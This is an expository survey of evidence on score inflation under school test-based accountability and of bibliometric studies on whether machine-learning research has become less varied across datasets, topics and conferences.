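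But the favoured pupils do not seem to have learned more as a result. Reback and colleagues looked at later scores on no-stakes tests for pupils whose third-grade scores had been close to their state's pass mark. These pupils gained no more than others from being in a school on the margin, although the estimates are too rough to rule out a small difference. Dee and Jacob found that the law raised mathematics scores on the national assessment among both weak and strong pupils. In Florida, accountability pressure led schools to do more for low-performing pupils, including tutoring and summer school.

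These findings may differ because extra coaching for pupils near the passing mark mostly helped them on the state test, or because Chicago and one school in Texas were not typical. The available studies cannot settle this. It is fairly clear that some schools rationed help in this way, but much less clear that weak pupils across the country learned less because of it.

The Indian bonuses rewarded improvement by any pupil, whatever the pupil's starting level. Teachers could earn as much by helping a very weak child as by helping an average one, so they had no reason to ration their help. After two years, pupils at every starting level had gained at least 0.1 standard deviations. Weak pupils were no more likely to miss the tests in schools with bonuses than in schools without them, so teachers do not seem to have raised their averages by keeping those children away.

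## Whether higher test scores meant more learning

Scores on many American state tests rose quickly in the 1990s and 2000s. Some of the rise came from pupils learning more, and some from teachers working out what would be on the test. Researchers separate the two by checking whether scores rose as much on a second test.

### Checking one test against another

Teachers have little reason to prepare pupils for an audit test, because no school gains or loses by the result. Pupils who have become better at mathematics should do better on any sound mathematics test, but if they have mostly become better at the state's test, much of the gain will not appear on the audit test.

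Suppose a state's average score rises from 200 to 212 on a test with a standard deviation of 40, a gain of 0.30 standard deviations. On the audit test, which has a standard deviation of 100, the average for the same grade rises from 500 to 508, a gain of 0.08. The difference of 0.22 is the estimate of score inflation, and only about a quarter of the state's gain carried over to the audit test. The average pupil now does better than 62% of the earlier year's pupils on the state test, but only 53% on the audit test.

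The difference can have causes other than inflation. The two tests may cover different topics, and a state that teaches its own curriculum well should expect more progress on a test of that curriculum. Pupils may also try less hard when nothing depends on the result, although Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, argue that this should lower audit scores by about the same amount every year and so should not hide an improvement. Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, accepts that most studies cannot separate these explanations, but thinks inflation is likely when the difference is large and the tests are meant to measure much the same thing. An audit can also miss some inflation if it uses the same types of question as the state test, because coaching for one test will then raise scores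 on the other.

Koretz and three colleagues published the first study of this kind in 1991. They studied a school district where third-graders' mathematics scores fell by half a school year as soon as it switched to a new test. Over the next four years, according to Tes, scores climbed back to the old level. The researchers then gave the old test to pupils in a random sample of classrooms. These pupils scored half a school year lower than pupils had in the test's final year of use. Teachers had apparently replaced material from the old test with material from the new one, and the pupils were probably no better at mathematics overall. The district had no penalties like those introduced later, but Koretz says that its teachers felt strong pressure to raise scores.

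Few researchers have been able to repeat the exercise, partly because politicians who can point to rising scores have little reason to pay for an independent check. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, also criticise test makers, who often establish that a student's score means what it should but leave others to evaluate its use in accountability. A test can pass the test makers' check and still produce misleading scores once jobs depend on the results.

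### Kentucky, Texas and Chicago

In the early 1990s Kentucky introduced a test that relied mainly on written answers, and paid bonuses to schools whose results improved enough. Policymakers hoped that written tasks would avoid the drill and inflated scores that had come with multiple-choice tests. *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (Koretz and Barron, 1999) compared gains on the state test with gains on the National Assessment of Educational Progress. In fourth-grade reading, none of the state's very large gain appeared on the national assessment, and in mathematics about a quarter of the gain did.

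| Pupils and subject | Years | Gain on the state test | Gain on the national assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, grade 4 reading | 1992–94 | 0.76 | −0.03 |
| Kentucky, grade 4 mathematics | 1992–96 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Kentucky, grade 8 mathematics | 1992–96 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Texas, grade 4 reading | 1994–98 | 0.31 to 0.49 | 0.13 to 0.15 |

(The gains are in standard deviations. The Texas ranges cover pupils of different racial and ethnic groups.)

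Weak motivation is a poor explanation for Kentucky's results. High-school pupils also made large gains in mathematics on the state test, but scores hardly moved on the ACT, a college admission test that matters a great deal to the people who take it. In a survey reported in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996), teachers attributed their schools' first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills.

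The reading result looks less bleak over a longer period. Kentucky's fourth-graders scored higher on the national assessment in 1998 than in 1994, but the state had left some pupils with disabilities out of the sample, which cast doubt on the gain. A researcher then compared the excluded pupils with similar pupils who had taken the state's own reading test. Hoff (1999) reported in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* that the gain was about as large as officials had first announced. Reading scores rose across the country in those years, so the state's testing may not have caused the gain.

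Texas mattered more, because George W. Bush was running for president as its governor and later signed a federal law with a similar design. Klein and colleagues found that its fourth-graders' reading gains on the national assessment were about the same as the rest of the country's, but their gains on the state test were several times larger. The exception was fourth-grade mathematics, in which Texas pupils gained between 0.25 and 0.43 standard deviations on the national assessment from 1992 to 1996, well ahead of the national trend, though the state test again showed a larger rise. According to Education Next's *RAND versus RAND*, the report appeared two weeks before the election and seemed to contradict an earlier RAND report that had praised Texas's results. The two teams had asked different questions, and the earlier one had found that Texas did unusually well compared with other states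 after allowing for pupils' backgrounds.

The state test also gave a false impression of racial gaps. By 1998 the gap in fourth-grade reading between white and black pupils in Texas was a full standard deviation on the national assessment, slightly wider than in 1994. On the state test it was about half as large and shrinking fast. This weakens the civil rights organisations' case for relying on state tests to reveal such gaps. Klein and colleagues suggest that schools with many poor and minority pupils may have spent more time on test preparation. Part of the narrowing on the state test may also have occurred because the test was easy, which left strong pupils little room to improve.

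In 1997 Klein's team gave three more tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the state test. Schools that did well on one of the team's tests tended to do well on the others, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship). But a school's average on the state mathematics test had a correlation of only 0.02 with its average on the team's mathematics test. Schools with more poor pupils scored lower on the added tests, as they do almost everywhere, but this pattern was missing from the state mathematics scores. If these results held across Texas, officials could not have used the state's scores to tell better schools from worse ones, but Klein's team was reluctant to generalise from 20 schools in one part of the state.

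Chicago provides a better comparison over time. From 1996 the city put schools on probation if too few pupils reached national norms, and held back pupils in certain grades who scored below a cut-off. In a 2005 paper, the economist Brian Jacob found that reading and mathematics scores on the high-stakes test then rose by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, compared with the city's earlier trend and with other large Midwestern districts. Pupils also took a state test with much lower stakes. Older pupils improved on it, but younger pupils did no better than before. After analysing the individual questions, Jacob concluded that most of the rise on the high-stakes test came from skills specific to that test and from greater effort by pupils. Schools also placed more pupils in special education, and made more pupils repeat a year before they reached the grades in which scores counted most.

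The best recent evidence comes from a nationwide study, *Two Watches* (2026), in which reardon, Ho and Min compared 628 pairs of two-year changes in state and national test scores between 2009 and 2024. They left out the years around the pandemic and any period in which a state had changed its test or pass marks. State scores rose by about 0.05 standard deviations more than national scores every two years. From 2022 to 2024, state scores rose by 0.050 on average, while national scores fell by 0.002. Earlier studies found a difference of about 0.08 every two years, both in four states in the 1990s and in 26 states between 2003 and 2005.

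These differences are far smaller than Kentucky's, but they would add up to a quarter of a standard deviation over ten years if a state never changed its test. They vary a good deal, and between 2011 and 2013 there was no difference. As Reardon and colleagues acknowledge, the same pattern would arise if teachers were focusing on their state's curriculum, as they should.

### Learning the test inside a subject

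Koretz distinguishes two ways in which ordinary lessons can inflate scores. Teachers can shift time towards frequently tested topics, which he calls reallocation, or coach pupils in features of the test that have nothing to do with the subject, such as the layout of its questions.

He gives an example of coaching from a preparation book for the Massachusetts test. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle add up to the square of the longest. Test writers like the few triangles whose sides are all whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, because the arithmetic is easy. The book advised pupils to memorise the common sets. A pupil who has done so can answer many questions instantly and would appear from the test to understand the theorem, but will be stuck on a triangle whose shorter sides are 4 and 5, because the longest side is the square root of 41.

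Holcombe, Jennings and Koretz (2013), in *The roots of score inflation*, looked for features of the Massachusetts and New York mathematics tests that could let scores rise without a matching gain in learning. Some parts of the standards, the official lists of what pupils should learn, rarely or never appeared on the tests. Others appeared repeatedly in much the same form, so pupils could practise that kind of question instead of learning the underlying idea.

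Jennings and Bearak (2014), in *"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era*, used pupils' answers to individual mathematics and reading questions in three states to look for signs that teachers had taken advantage of predictable tests. In each state, a small number of standards accounted for a large share of the marks year after year, while the tests consistently left others out. Pupils did better on questions about standards that had carried more marks in previous years, as we would expect if teachers had studied past papers. But test writers may also favour central topics that teachers would have emphasised anyway, so teaching to the test may not explain all of the advantage.

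Texas published its questions after each test and wrote new ones that looked very similar. In *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, Jacob (2007) compared the state test with the national one question by question. Differences in the skills tested and the question formats could account for the faster rise in state scores among fourth-graders, but not among eighth-graders. Predictable questions therefore probably explain much of the score inflation, but not all of it.

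### Cheating, and gains that did not last

Some of the gains were fraudulent. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and the economist Steven Levitt searched Chicago's test records for classrooms where an adult had probably changed pupils' answers. They looked for classes whose scores jumped in one year and fell back the next, when the pupils had a different teacher, and for odd answer patterns, such as many pupils giving the same answers to a run of difficult questions but missing easy ones. Few honest classes would show both signs. Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating took place in at least 4% to 5% of the city's elementary classrooms each year, and that its frequency responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives.

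The school district later let the researchers choose classes to retest under supervision. Scores in the classes they suspected of cheating fell by more than a year's worth of learning. Classes that had made large gains without suspicious answers mostly kept those gains, which is good evidence that the method separated cheating from good teaching.

Cheating on this scale explains little of Chicago's overall rise. If 5% of classes each gained a false year of progress, the city's average would rise by only a twentieth of a year. Some teachers had also been cheating before the stakes went up, so not all of the cheating could have contributed to the rise. Cheating was far worse in Atlanta, where state investigators named 178 teachers and principals in 44 schools in 2011, after the city had won praise for its scores for years.

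Richard Phelps argues in *Source of Lake Wobegon* that lax test security causes inflated scores, whatever the stakes. The title refers to a fictional town where all the children are above average, and to a 1980s finding that nearly every American state claimed to be above the national average. Phelps has a point about the older studies, since the district in the 1991 study had no formal penalties and schools of that period often used the same test booklets for years. Texas also let teachers give the state test to their own pupils. But tighter security would not stop teachers from noticing which topics come up every year, and Jennings and Bearak's results are hard to explain by poor security alone.

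An experiment shows how a reward can raise scores without much learning. Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer studied 100 primary schools in rural western Kenya, 50 of which were chosen at random to join a two-year prize scheme. Teachers could win prizes worth 21% to 43% of a month's salary if their school's results on the government's exams were good or had improved. The scheme penalised schools for pupils who missed the exams, to discourage teachers from keeping weak pupils away.

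In the second year, pupils in the prize schools scored about 0.14 standard deviations higher than others on the government exams. They did no better on a separate exam that did not count towards the prizes, and their advantage on the government exams faded after the scheme ended. The largest gain was in a paper on geography, history and Christian religion, which probably rewarded memorising facts more than the other papers did. Teachers were absent as often as before and set no more homework, but held more preparation sessions before the exams. More pupils sat the exams, as the penalty was meant to ensure, but no fewer dropped out of school.

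The Indian bonuses that Muralidharan and Sundararaman studied produced larger gains, which extended to subjects that earned no bonus and to unfamiliar questions written to test understanding. Both trials assigned schools at random, so the contrast is probably not due to a flaw in either. The Indian scheme paid teachers for every pupil's progress on tests that the researchers had designed partly to discourage rote learning, whereas the Kenyan scheme rewarded a school's average on familiar government exams. The schools also differed in other ways, so we cannot be sure which difference mattered most.

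### Gains that survived the check

The strongest evidence for accountability also comes from the national assessment. In a 2011 paper, Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob studied No Child Left Behind using the same comparison of states that Dee and colleagues used for teaching time. They found that by 2007 the law had raised fourth-graders' mathematics scores by about 0.23 standard deviations. They also found some improvement in eighth-grade mathematics, mainly among groups that had usually scored low, but none in fourth-grade reading.

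Klein and colleagues cite an effect of about 0.25 on third-graders' reading from small classes in a Tennessee experiment, so a gain of 0.23 is large for a law that mostly changed rules. Coaching for the national test probably doesn't explain the gain, because no school faced a penalty for its national scores. State tests cover some of the same ground, though, and preparing for them may have helped a little. As with teaching time, the law may not have caused the whole gain, because household incomes also rose in the same states.

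Koretz regards test-based accountability as a failure overall, but in a reply to a reviewer in Education Next's *A Realistic Perspective on High-Stakes Testing*, he called better mathematics among younger pupils its most substantial benefit. It is less clear that the benefit lasted. Between 1999 and 2012 the average mathematics score of 17-year-olds hardly changed on the long-running version of the national assessment, although by 2012 the oldest children taught under the law had reached that age. Teenagers may not try hard on a test that doesn't matter to them, but the younger children's gain was not visible in scores at the end of school.

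Another way to check whether pupils learned more is to look at their adult lives, because teachers cannot coach pupils for their wages at 25 as they can for a test. David Deming, Sarah Cohodes, Jennifer Jennings and Christopher Jencks followed Texas pupils who were in high school in the 1990s, under the system that Klein and colleagues doubted. Texas rated each school "Low-Performing", "Acceptable", "Recognized" or "Exemplary", based mainly on the share of pupils who passed the state test, both overall and within separate groups. The required pass rates rose over the years, so the same school could be safe from a low rating one year and at risk of one a few years later. Deming and colleagues estimated each school's chances of each rating and compared year groups that faced different amounts of pressure.

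| Pressure on the school | Effect on pupils |
|---|---|
| In danger of being rated Low-Performing | Higher test scores; more likely to attend and finish a four-year college; about 1% higher earnings at 25 |
| Close to a Recognized rating | No overall gain; low-scoring pupils were less likely to finish college and earned less at 25 |

In the schools in danger, pupils with low earlier scores gained the most. They scored higher in mathematics, took more mathematics courses and were more likely to graduate on time. Schools close to the higher rating placed more of their low scorers in special education, where pupils did not count towards the pass rate. This could raise a school's pass rate without any extra teaching, and those pupils were worse off for years afterwards.

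An earnings gain of 1% is small, but it applies to whole year groups and would be worth a lot if it lasted for a whole career. The study also shows that the inflated Texas scores partly reflected real learning. Pressure to avoid a bad rating seems to have led schools to teach weak pupils more, perhaps because a school with that many failing pupils could not reclassify them all. The result may not apply to primary schools, or to No Child Left Behind, which gave schools much less room to leave pupils out.

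### How much of a gain to believe

The figures from reardon and colleagues allow a rough answer for recent American tests. They wanted to know how a state's national score had really changed, given only the change on its own test. The best estimate on their model is

expected national gain = average national gain + 0.22 × (state's own gain − average gain on state tests)

In the data since 2015, the average two-year change was −0.008 on the national assessment and 0.041 on state tests. About a fifth of a state's above-average gain on its own test also appears on the national assessment, and most of the rest is specific to the state's test. If a state reported a gain of 0.141, which is 0.10 above average, its expected gain on the national assessment would be only −0.008 + 0.022, or about 0.014.

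This estimate is usually closer to the truth than the national assessment's own result for the state. Its typical error is 0.025, against 0.046 for the national assessment, which tests only about 1,750 pupils in each state, grade and subject. Over two years, sampling error in the national assessment can easily be larger than a real change. State tests cover nearly every pupil, so their results are precise even though they are biased. Much of the estimate's advantage comes from caution, though, because guessing that every state matched the national average would give a typical error of about 0.032, and using the state's own score improves on that only modestly. An audit of this size can check states together or over many years, but it is poor at catching one state in one two-year period.

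Score gains should be discounted more when the test is new. In 2000 Education Week described a cycle that Koretz called "pretty much universal": a new test produces poor results at first, then about two years of fast gains, then a plateau and eventually a slow decline. The fast gains come when teachers and pupils have the most to learn about the test itself, and Kentucky's very large gains came in this period. Gains in reading are also more doubtful than gains in primary mathematics, where the national assessment has confirmed part of the improvement. Any gain is suspect if fewer weak pupils took the test than before.

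Koretz says his research shows that score inflation varies systematically with the kinds of pupils a school has. If every school's scores were inflated equally, the order of schools would stay the same, and comparing them with one another would avoid most of these problems. Because inflation varies, schools that prepare pupils most narrowly may rank higher in a league table of state test results, and parents who use the table cannot tell them from the schools that teach best.

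## Whether machine-learning research has become less varied

Researchers can ask teachers how many hours a week they spend on science, but there is no similar record of how a research field spends its time. To find out whether machine learning has narrowed, researchers have instead counted the datasets used in its papers, the topics covered, the words in the abstracts and the conferences where the papers appear. These counts measure different things, and their results do not all agree.

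### More papers on the same datasets

*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) was the first study to count dataset use across the whole field. Its data came from Papers With Code, a website where volunteers and software recorded which datasets each paper used. The study covered 26,691 papers and 2,063 datasets. Koch and colleagues sorted the papers into 133 communities, each working on one kind of task, such as recognising faces or judging whether a review is favourable.

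For each community they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. It is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally often, and close to 1 if nearly all of them use the same one. The formula is

G = (differences in use between datasets, added up over all pairs, with each pair counted twice) / (2 × number of datasets × total uses)

Suppose a community has three datasets, which 8, 1 and 1 papers use. The differences between pairs are 7, 7 and 0, which add up to 14, or 28 with each pair counted twice. The denominator is 2 × 3 × 10 = 60, so G is 28/60, or 0.47. With three datasets, this formula cannot give more than 0.67, however uneven the use is. Koch and colleagues therefore multiplied each result by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of datasets. Here that is 3/2, so the corrected figure is 0.70.

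The Gini coefficient rose by an estimated 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, after allowing for the size and age of each community. By 2020 the median community's coefficient was 0.60. The Gini coefficient for incomes is about 0.41 in the United States and 0.63 in South Africa, the most unequal country on the World Bank's list. Concentration rose less in language research, and whether it rose there at all depended on the statistical model.

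Many communities also relied on datasets that other communities had built for something else. In the median community, these borrowed datasets accounted for about 58% of dataset use. The share was 72% in computer vision and 27% in language research. Fewer than 8% of papers on generating images tested their systems on a dataset designed for that purpose. In the median community, 62.5% of the different datasets in use were made for its own task, but researchers used them less often than the borrowed ones.

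Twelve institutions, mostly elite Western universities and companies, supplied the datasets that accounted for more than half of all use. Companies, the US military or the Chinese government had provided all the funding for four of the eight main face-recognition datasets. Two of the eight have since been withdrawn, one after a dispute over privacy.

Koch and colleagues think some concentration is healthy, because a community learns whether a benchmark is good only by using it a lot. Some data, such as medical records or logs from self-driving cars, are also hard for most groups to obtain. But Koch and colleagues worry that a few institutions can influence what the field treats as progress.

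The Gini coefficient can rise even when researchers are using more datasets. Suppose a community has two datasets and five papers use each, so its coefficient is 0. The community then builds three more, and one paper uses each. The corrected coefficient rises to 0.46, although the community now uses five datasets and relies less on the original two. Many communities were building datasets that few people used, so some of the measured rise may have happened this way. That would still mean that new datasets had trouble attracting users, but this is a different problem from researchers abandoning variety.

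### Which benchmarks people take up

Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) also used Papers With Code to follow 3,765 vision and language benchmarks in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*. Only about half had results from three or more different dates. Among datasets that first appeared in 2018, roughly the most popular fifth featured in as many papers as all the rest. Across all years, the most popular 10% of language datasets featured in as many papers as all other language datasets, and the same was true of the most popular 5% in vision.

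They also classified each benchmark every year as new, producing a record score, in use without a new record, or out of use. In language research, people created benchmarks fastest between 2015 and 2018. Fewer new ones appeared in 2020, and most of those tested reasoning. Very few benchmarks dropped out of use before 2020, but from 2019 many produced no new records.

Ott and colleagues compared 20 heavily used datasets from 2018 with 20 that hardly anyone used to see what made a dataset popular. Of the popular datasets, 35% came with their own leaderboard, compared with none of the others. Half of the popular datasets had a first or last author from a leading company or university, compared with a fifth of the others. Popular datasets also tended to suit more than one kind of task. Launching a dataset as part of a competition made no clear difference. None of these traits shows that a dataset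 is a good test, so convenience and prestige may explain much of the popular datasets' success.

The same group had earlier compared medical benchmarks with what doctors said they wanted from AI. Doctors most wanted help with documentation and administration, and the group found no benchmarks for these tasks. The benchmarks clearly didn't match what doctors wanted, but this doesn't show that the lack of benchmarks kept people from working on these tasks. Companies have since sold hospitals a lot of software that writes up consultations.

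Ott and colleagues checked a sample of papers and estimated that Papers With Code had captured only about a third of record-setting results. Koch and colleagues found that the papers it missed mostly had little influence. Their data on concentration stop in 2020, before chatbots changed what most of the field worked on.

### Counting topics

A community can test many ideas on one dataset, so Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, looked at subject matter instead. They identified the AI papers among 1.84 million articles posted on the preprint site arXiv by August 2020. A program then grouped the words in the abstracts into topics, based on which words tended to appear together. Removing generic topics left more than 500.

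They measured thematic diversity, which depends on how many topics a field covers, how evenly researchers spread their work among them, and how different the topics are. No single number captures all of this, so they used three measures. Balance measures only how evenly the work is spread. Weitzman's measure, which comes from the study of biological diversity, reflects only how different the topics are. The Rao-Stirling index combines the two.

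An invented example shows how they can disagree. Two fields have the same three topics: neural networks for pictures, neural networks for text, and logic. On a scale of difference from 0 to 1, the two neural-network topics are 0.2 apart, and each is 0.9 from logic. Papers in the first field cover the three topics equally. In the second, only 2% of papers are about logic.

| Measure | How it works here | A third of papers on each topic | 49%, 49% and 2% |
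|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | Square each topic's share and add (lower means more even) | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Weitzman | Join the closest topics first, as in a family tree, and add the distances | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Rao-Stirling | For each pair, multiply both shares by the distance, then add | 0.22 | 0.07 |

The second field is much less varied by the first and third measures. Weitzman's measure is the same for both fields, because it gives a topic with a handful of papers as much weight as one with thousands.

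In the real data, balance and the Rao-Stirling index rose strongly after 2012 and then stayed flat from about 2017. Weitzman's measure rose and levelled off earlier. Balance and the Rao-Stirling index reflect how researchers' work is spread across topics, so they are more useful for judging whether researchers moved their effort. Weitzman's measure is closer to Lotfi and colleagues' worry about ideas dying out, because it describes which topics exist anywhere in the field. An idea can survive with very few people working on it.

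The range of topics grew after 2012, even though benchmarks were already well established and deep learning was taking over. This fits poorly with the view that benchmarks steadily narrow a field. The rise may reflect how tiny the field had been, since 94% of the AI papers in the data date from after 2012. Klinger and colleagues tested this by drawing 1,000 papers from each year between 2010 and 2020. The pattern was much the same, although in some versions of the test diversity fell slightly at the end.

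They also compared papers with and without company authors. In repeated samples of 1,000 papers published after 2015, company research was less varied on every version of all three measures. It leaned towards language, vision, online recommendations and the hardware for deep learning. Academic researchers did relatively more work on health, ethics and older methods based on logic.

The difference between individual organisations was less clear. Among 188 of the most active, companies usually did a narrower range of research than universities that published as much, but the gap was often small enough to be due to chance. The narrowest group included the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley, Stanford, Google and Microsoft. Klinger and colleagues caution that these rankings are imprecise. If they are roughly right, prestigious universities and large companies were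 working on much the same topics.

### Computer science since 2020

More recent studies extend to 2025, but the largest ones cover all of computer science. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, took the ten most distinctive words from the abstracts of 7.2 million computer-science papers published since 1990 and calculated a Gini coefficient for how unevenly each year's papers used them. The coefficient stayed flat for decades, and the 2012 ImageNet result had no visible effect on it. After the transformer appeared in 2017, it rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in eight years. These values cannot be compared with the 0.60 for datasets, because words and datasets are distributed differently. Citations also became more concentrated. Their coefficient rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69 and has since fallen slightly.

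Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, compared the vocabularies of randomly chosen pairs of papers from a set of about 440,000 computer-science papers. The distance between two papers is 0 if they use the same words in the same proportions, and 1 if they share no words. The average distance in computer science fell almost in a straight line from 2015 to 2025, but barely changed in mathematics and physics.

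The fall began well before ChatGPT and slowed slightly afterwards, but did not reverse. The average distance for technical terms shrank by about 0.0019 a year between 2015 and 2022, then by 0.0011 a year. The slowdown is statistically significant for technical terms but not for words in general.

The total change is also small. At those rates, the average distance in technical terms fell by less than 0.02 over ten years, and two randomly chosen papers still have very little in common. Part of the fall may not reflect a change in topics. Bekkerman and colleagues found that a similar decline in biomedical papers largely disappeared when they removed standard passages about licences and authors' contributions. They made no such correction for computer science, where papers have also become more alike in form. The share that follow the same sequence of seven sections rose from 1% to 19%.

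Computer science can also become more uniform without AI research becoming narrower, if AI's share of papers grows. According to Lu and colleagues, that share rose from 40% in 2017 to more than 55% in 2025. Suppose two AI papers are 0.90 apart on average and any other pair is 0.98 apart. When AI makes up 40% of papers, 16% of random pairs consist of two AI papers, and the average distance is 0.967. When AI makes up 55%, 30% of pairs do, and the average falls to 0.956. This fall is about as large as the one Bekkerman and colleagues measured, even though AI papers in the example are as varied as before.

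Lu and colleagues identified 918,862 times when a researcher's main area changed from one active year to the next, and 54% of these moves were into AI. Computer science has narrowed in this sense, much as a school's teaching does when it moves hours from history to mathematics. These figures don't show whether the range of work within AI has shrunk.

Lu and colleagues also tried to count ideas, treating each noun that appeared in at least ten papers two years running as one idea. By this measure, AI kept producing new ideas faster than the rest of computer science, where the rate fell below its pre-2012 level. They argue that each breakthrough brings a burst of new ideas that runs out sooner than the one before, but they admit that the years since 2022 are too few to be sure about the latest burst. Nouns are also a poor measure of ideas, because an old method can get a new name and a new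 use of an old method may not need a new noun.

### Inside machine learning since 2020

Studies of AI conferences come closer to the original question. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, extracted keywords from 80,814 papers at five leading conferences between 2017 and 2025. Two topics, language models and diffusion models, grew very quickly. Diffusion models generate images by gradually removing noise.

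| Topic in a paper's keywords | Share of papers, 2022 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | under 4% | 8% | 19% |
| Diffusion models | 1.5% | 6% | 11% |

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, grew from 138 papers to 1,202 over the whole period. Its share of papers stayed at about 6% because the conferences grew about as fast.

The number of papers on some older language problems has fallen or stopped growing. At ACL, the main language conference, papers on machine translation peaked at 64 in 2019 and have been flat since 2022, although the conference accepted three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019. Papers on correcting grammar, or on working out which meaning of a word a sentence uses, also levelled off or declined. This is better evidence of crowding out than Koch and Peterson had for machine-learning methods, where the rivals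 of neural networks made up a smaller share of papers but did not fall in number.

Some of the change may be only in labels, since a researcher who translates with a large language model may now describe the paper as being about language models. New subjects have also appeared under the heading of language models. Between 2024 and 2025, papers on reasoning rose from 47 to 216, and papers on models that look up documents before answering rose from 22 to 97. Papers on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a network do, rose from 13 in 2023 to 100 in 2025. Lotfi and colleagues fear that benchmarks will hold back this kind of work because it has no agreed measure of success. It has grown quickly so far, though it made up only about 0.5% of the papers at these conferences.

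*How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) compared papers from 2022–24 with papers from 2019–21. Seven of the ten fastest-growing topics were in computer vision, and the five that declined most were all in general machine learning. Those five included the theory of fairness, classical statistical inference and offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from recorded experience. But Khanbayov and Kurban found that papers on offline reinforcement learning increased 1.6-fold after 2022. Results for individual topics evidently depend a good deal on the choice of conferences, years and keywords.

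The recent evidence on datasets is patchier. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) found that benchmark papers rose from 10% of its sample in 2022 to 18% in 2025. Use of ImageNet peaked in 2022. From 2023, many researchers turned to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions across academic subjects, and to GSM8K and MATH, two collections of mathematics problems. The field has more benchmarks and new favourites, but these findings don't show whether dataset use is more or less concentrated than in 2020.

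Two specialities have more direct measurements. *LAND* (2026) reports that the Gini coefficient for dataset citations has risen slowly in neuromorphic computing, which builds hardware and software modelled on nerve cells, and reached its highest value, 0.65, in 2025. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) reports a coefficient of 0.51, stable since 2023, for research on large general-purpose models for satellite images and maps.

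The complaint about geospatial research is that papers share too few benchmarks. The 152 papers used 401 benchmarks, and the number used in only one paper grew from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025. Without a common set of tests, readers cannot tell which model is best. Donoho and other supporters of shared tests would recognise this problem, which a Gini coefficient does not reveal.

### Language researchers at machine-learning conferences

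Researchers can also become more alike by publishing at the same conferences. *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences* (Jurgens, 2026) tracked 4,181 established researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The share of their papers that appeared at general machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML rose from about 4% in 2015 to 31% in 2025. The share at language conferences stayed close to 80% until 2020 and then fell to 63%.

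Newcomers also became more likely to publish mostly at general machine-learning conferences. Jurgens looked at where researchers published their first three papers as lead author. Among those who started in 2019, 84% published mostly at language conferences and 5% mostly at general machine-learning conferences. Among those who started in 2024, the shares were 74% and 21%. The trend held among doctoral students even after Jurgens allowed for where their supervisors usually published.

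Researchers might have moved because their topics changed, or because they began sending the same kind of paper to different conferences. Jurgens separated these explanations by estimating what would have happened if each topic had kept its usual mix of conferences. By this method, 58% of the gain at general machine-learning conferences came from researchers sending work on the same topics to different places. The decline at language conferences came mainly from a change in topics. These figures depend on how finely one divides the topics. With broad categories, the researchers who moved seemed to have kept their old interests as much as those who stayed, but with narrower categories, their topics had changed more.

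Citations may be one attraction of machine-learning conferences. Jurgens matched each paper at a general machine-learning conference with the three most similar language-conference papers from the same year, and the machine-learning papers received about 75% more citations. The gap was about 118% when he compared papers by the same researcher, so it is not simply due to better-known people choosing those conferences. He does not claim that the conference causes the extra citations, since papers with similar abstracts can still differ in quality.

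The study measures where people publish. Moving to another conference does not by itself narrow anyone's research, and it could even bring new subjects to machine learning. But if Koch and Peterson are right that the main machine-learning conferences expect record scores, more language research now has to meet that expectation. Jurgens did not test this. *Extracting Information About Publication Venues Using Citation-Informed Transformers* (2025) offers more evidence that the communities are merging. It found that papers at AAAI, a broad AI conference, have been growing steadily more similar to those at language conferences.

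Resources also affect which topics researchers work on. *Tracing Research Inequality in NLP* (Liang and Yu, 2025) studied language papers from 2010 to 2022. From 2016, language modelling, text generation and social-science applications became more common topics, while translation and grammatical analysis became less common. Teams from the best-funded tenth of institutions were more likely to work on the growing topics, and other teams on the shrinking ones. For most institutions, the funding figures were rough estimates based on publication records. If the pattern is real, poorer institutions are preserving some of the field's variety, perhaps because they cannot afford to switch topics.

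Translation and grammatical analysis, two of the topics that shrank, have some of the oldest shared tests in language research, while social-science applications have far fewer leaderboards. So researchers were evidently not just moving from problems without benchmarks to problems with them.

### Datasets, ideas and causes

Dataset counts are a poor guide to the variety of ideas. When researchers relied on the UCI archive, they shared a few small datasets but tried many methods on them. The geospatial researchers are in nearly the opposite position, with hundreds of benchmarks for one broad kind of model. Koch and colleagues' figures would not show whether a community had run out of ideas or was comparing many ideas fairly on a common test. Topic counts are a better guide, but they mostly record what a paper is about and can miss a new approach to an old subject.

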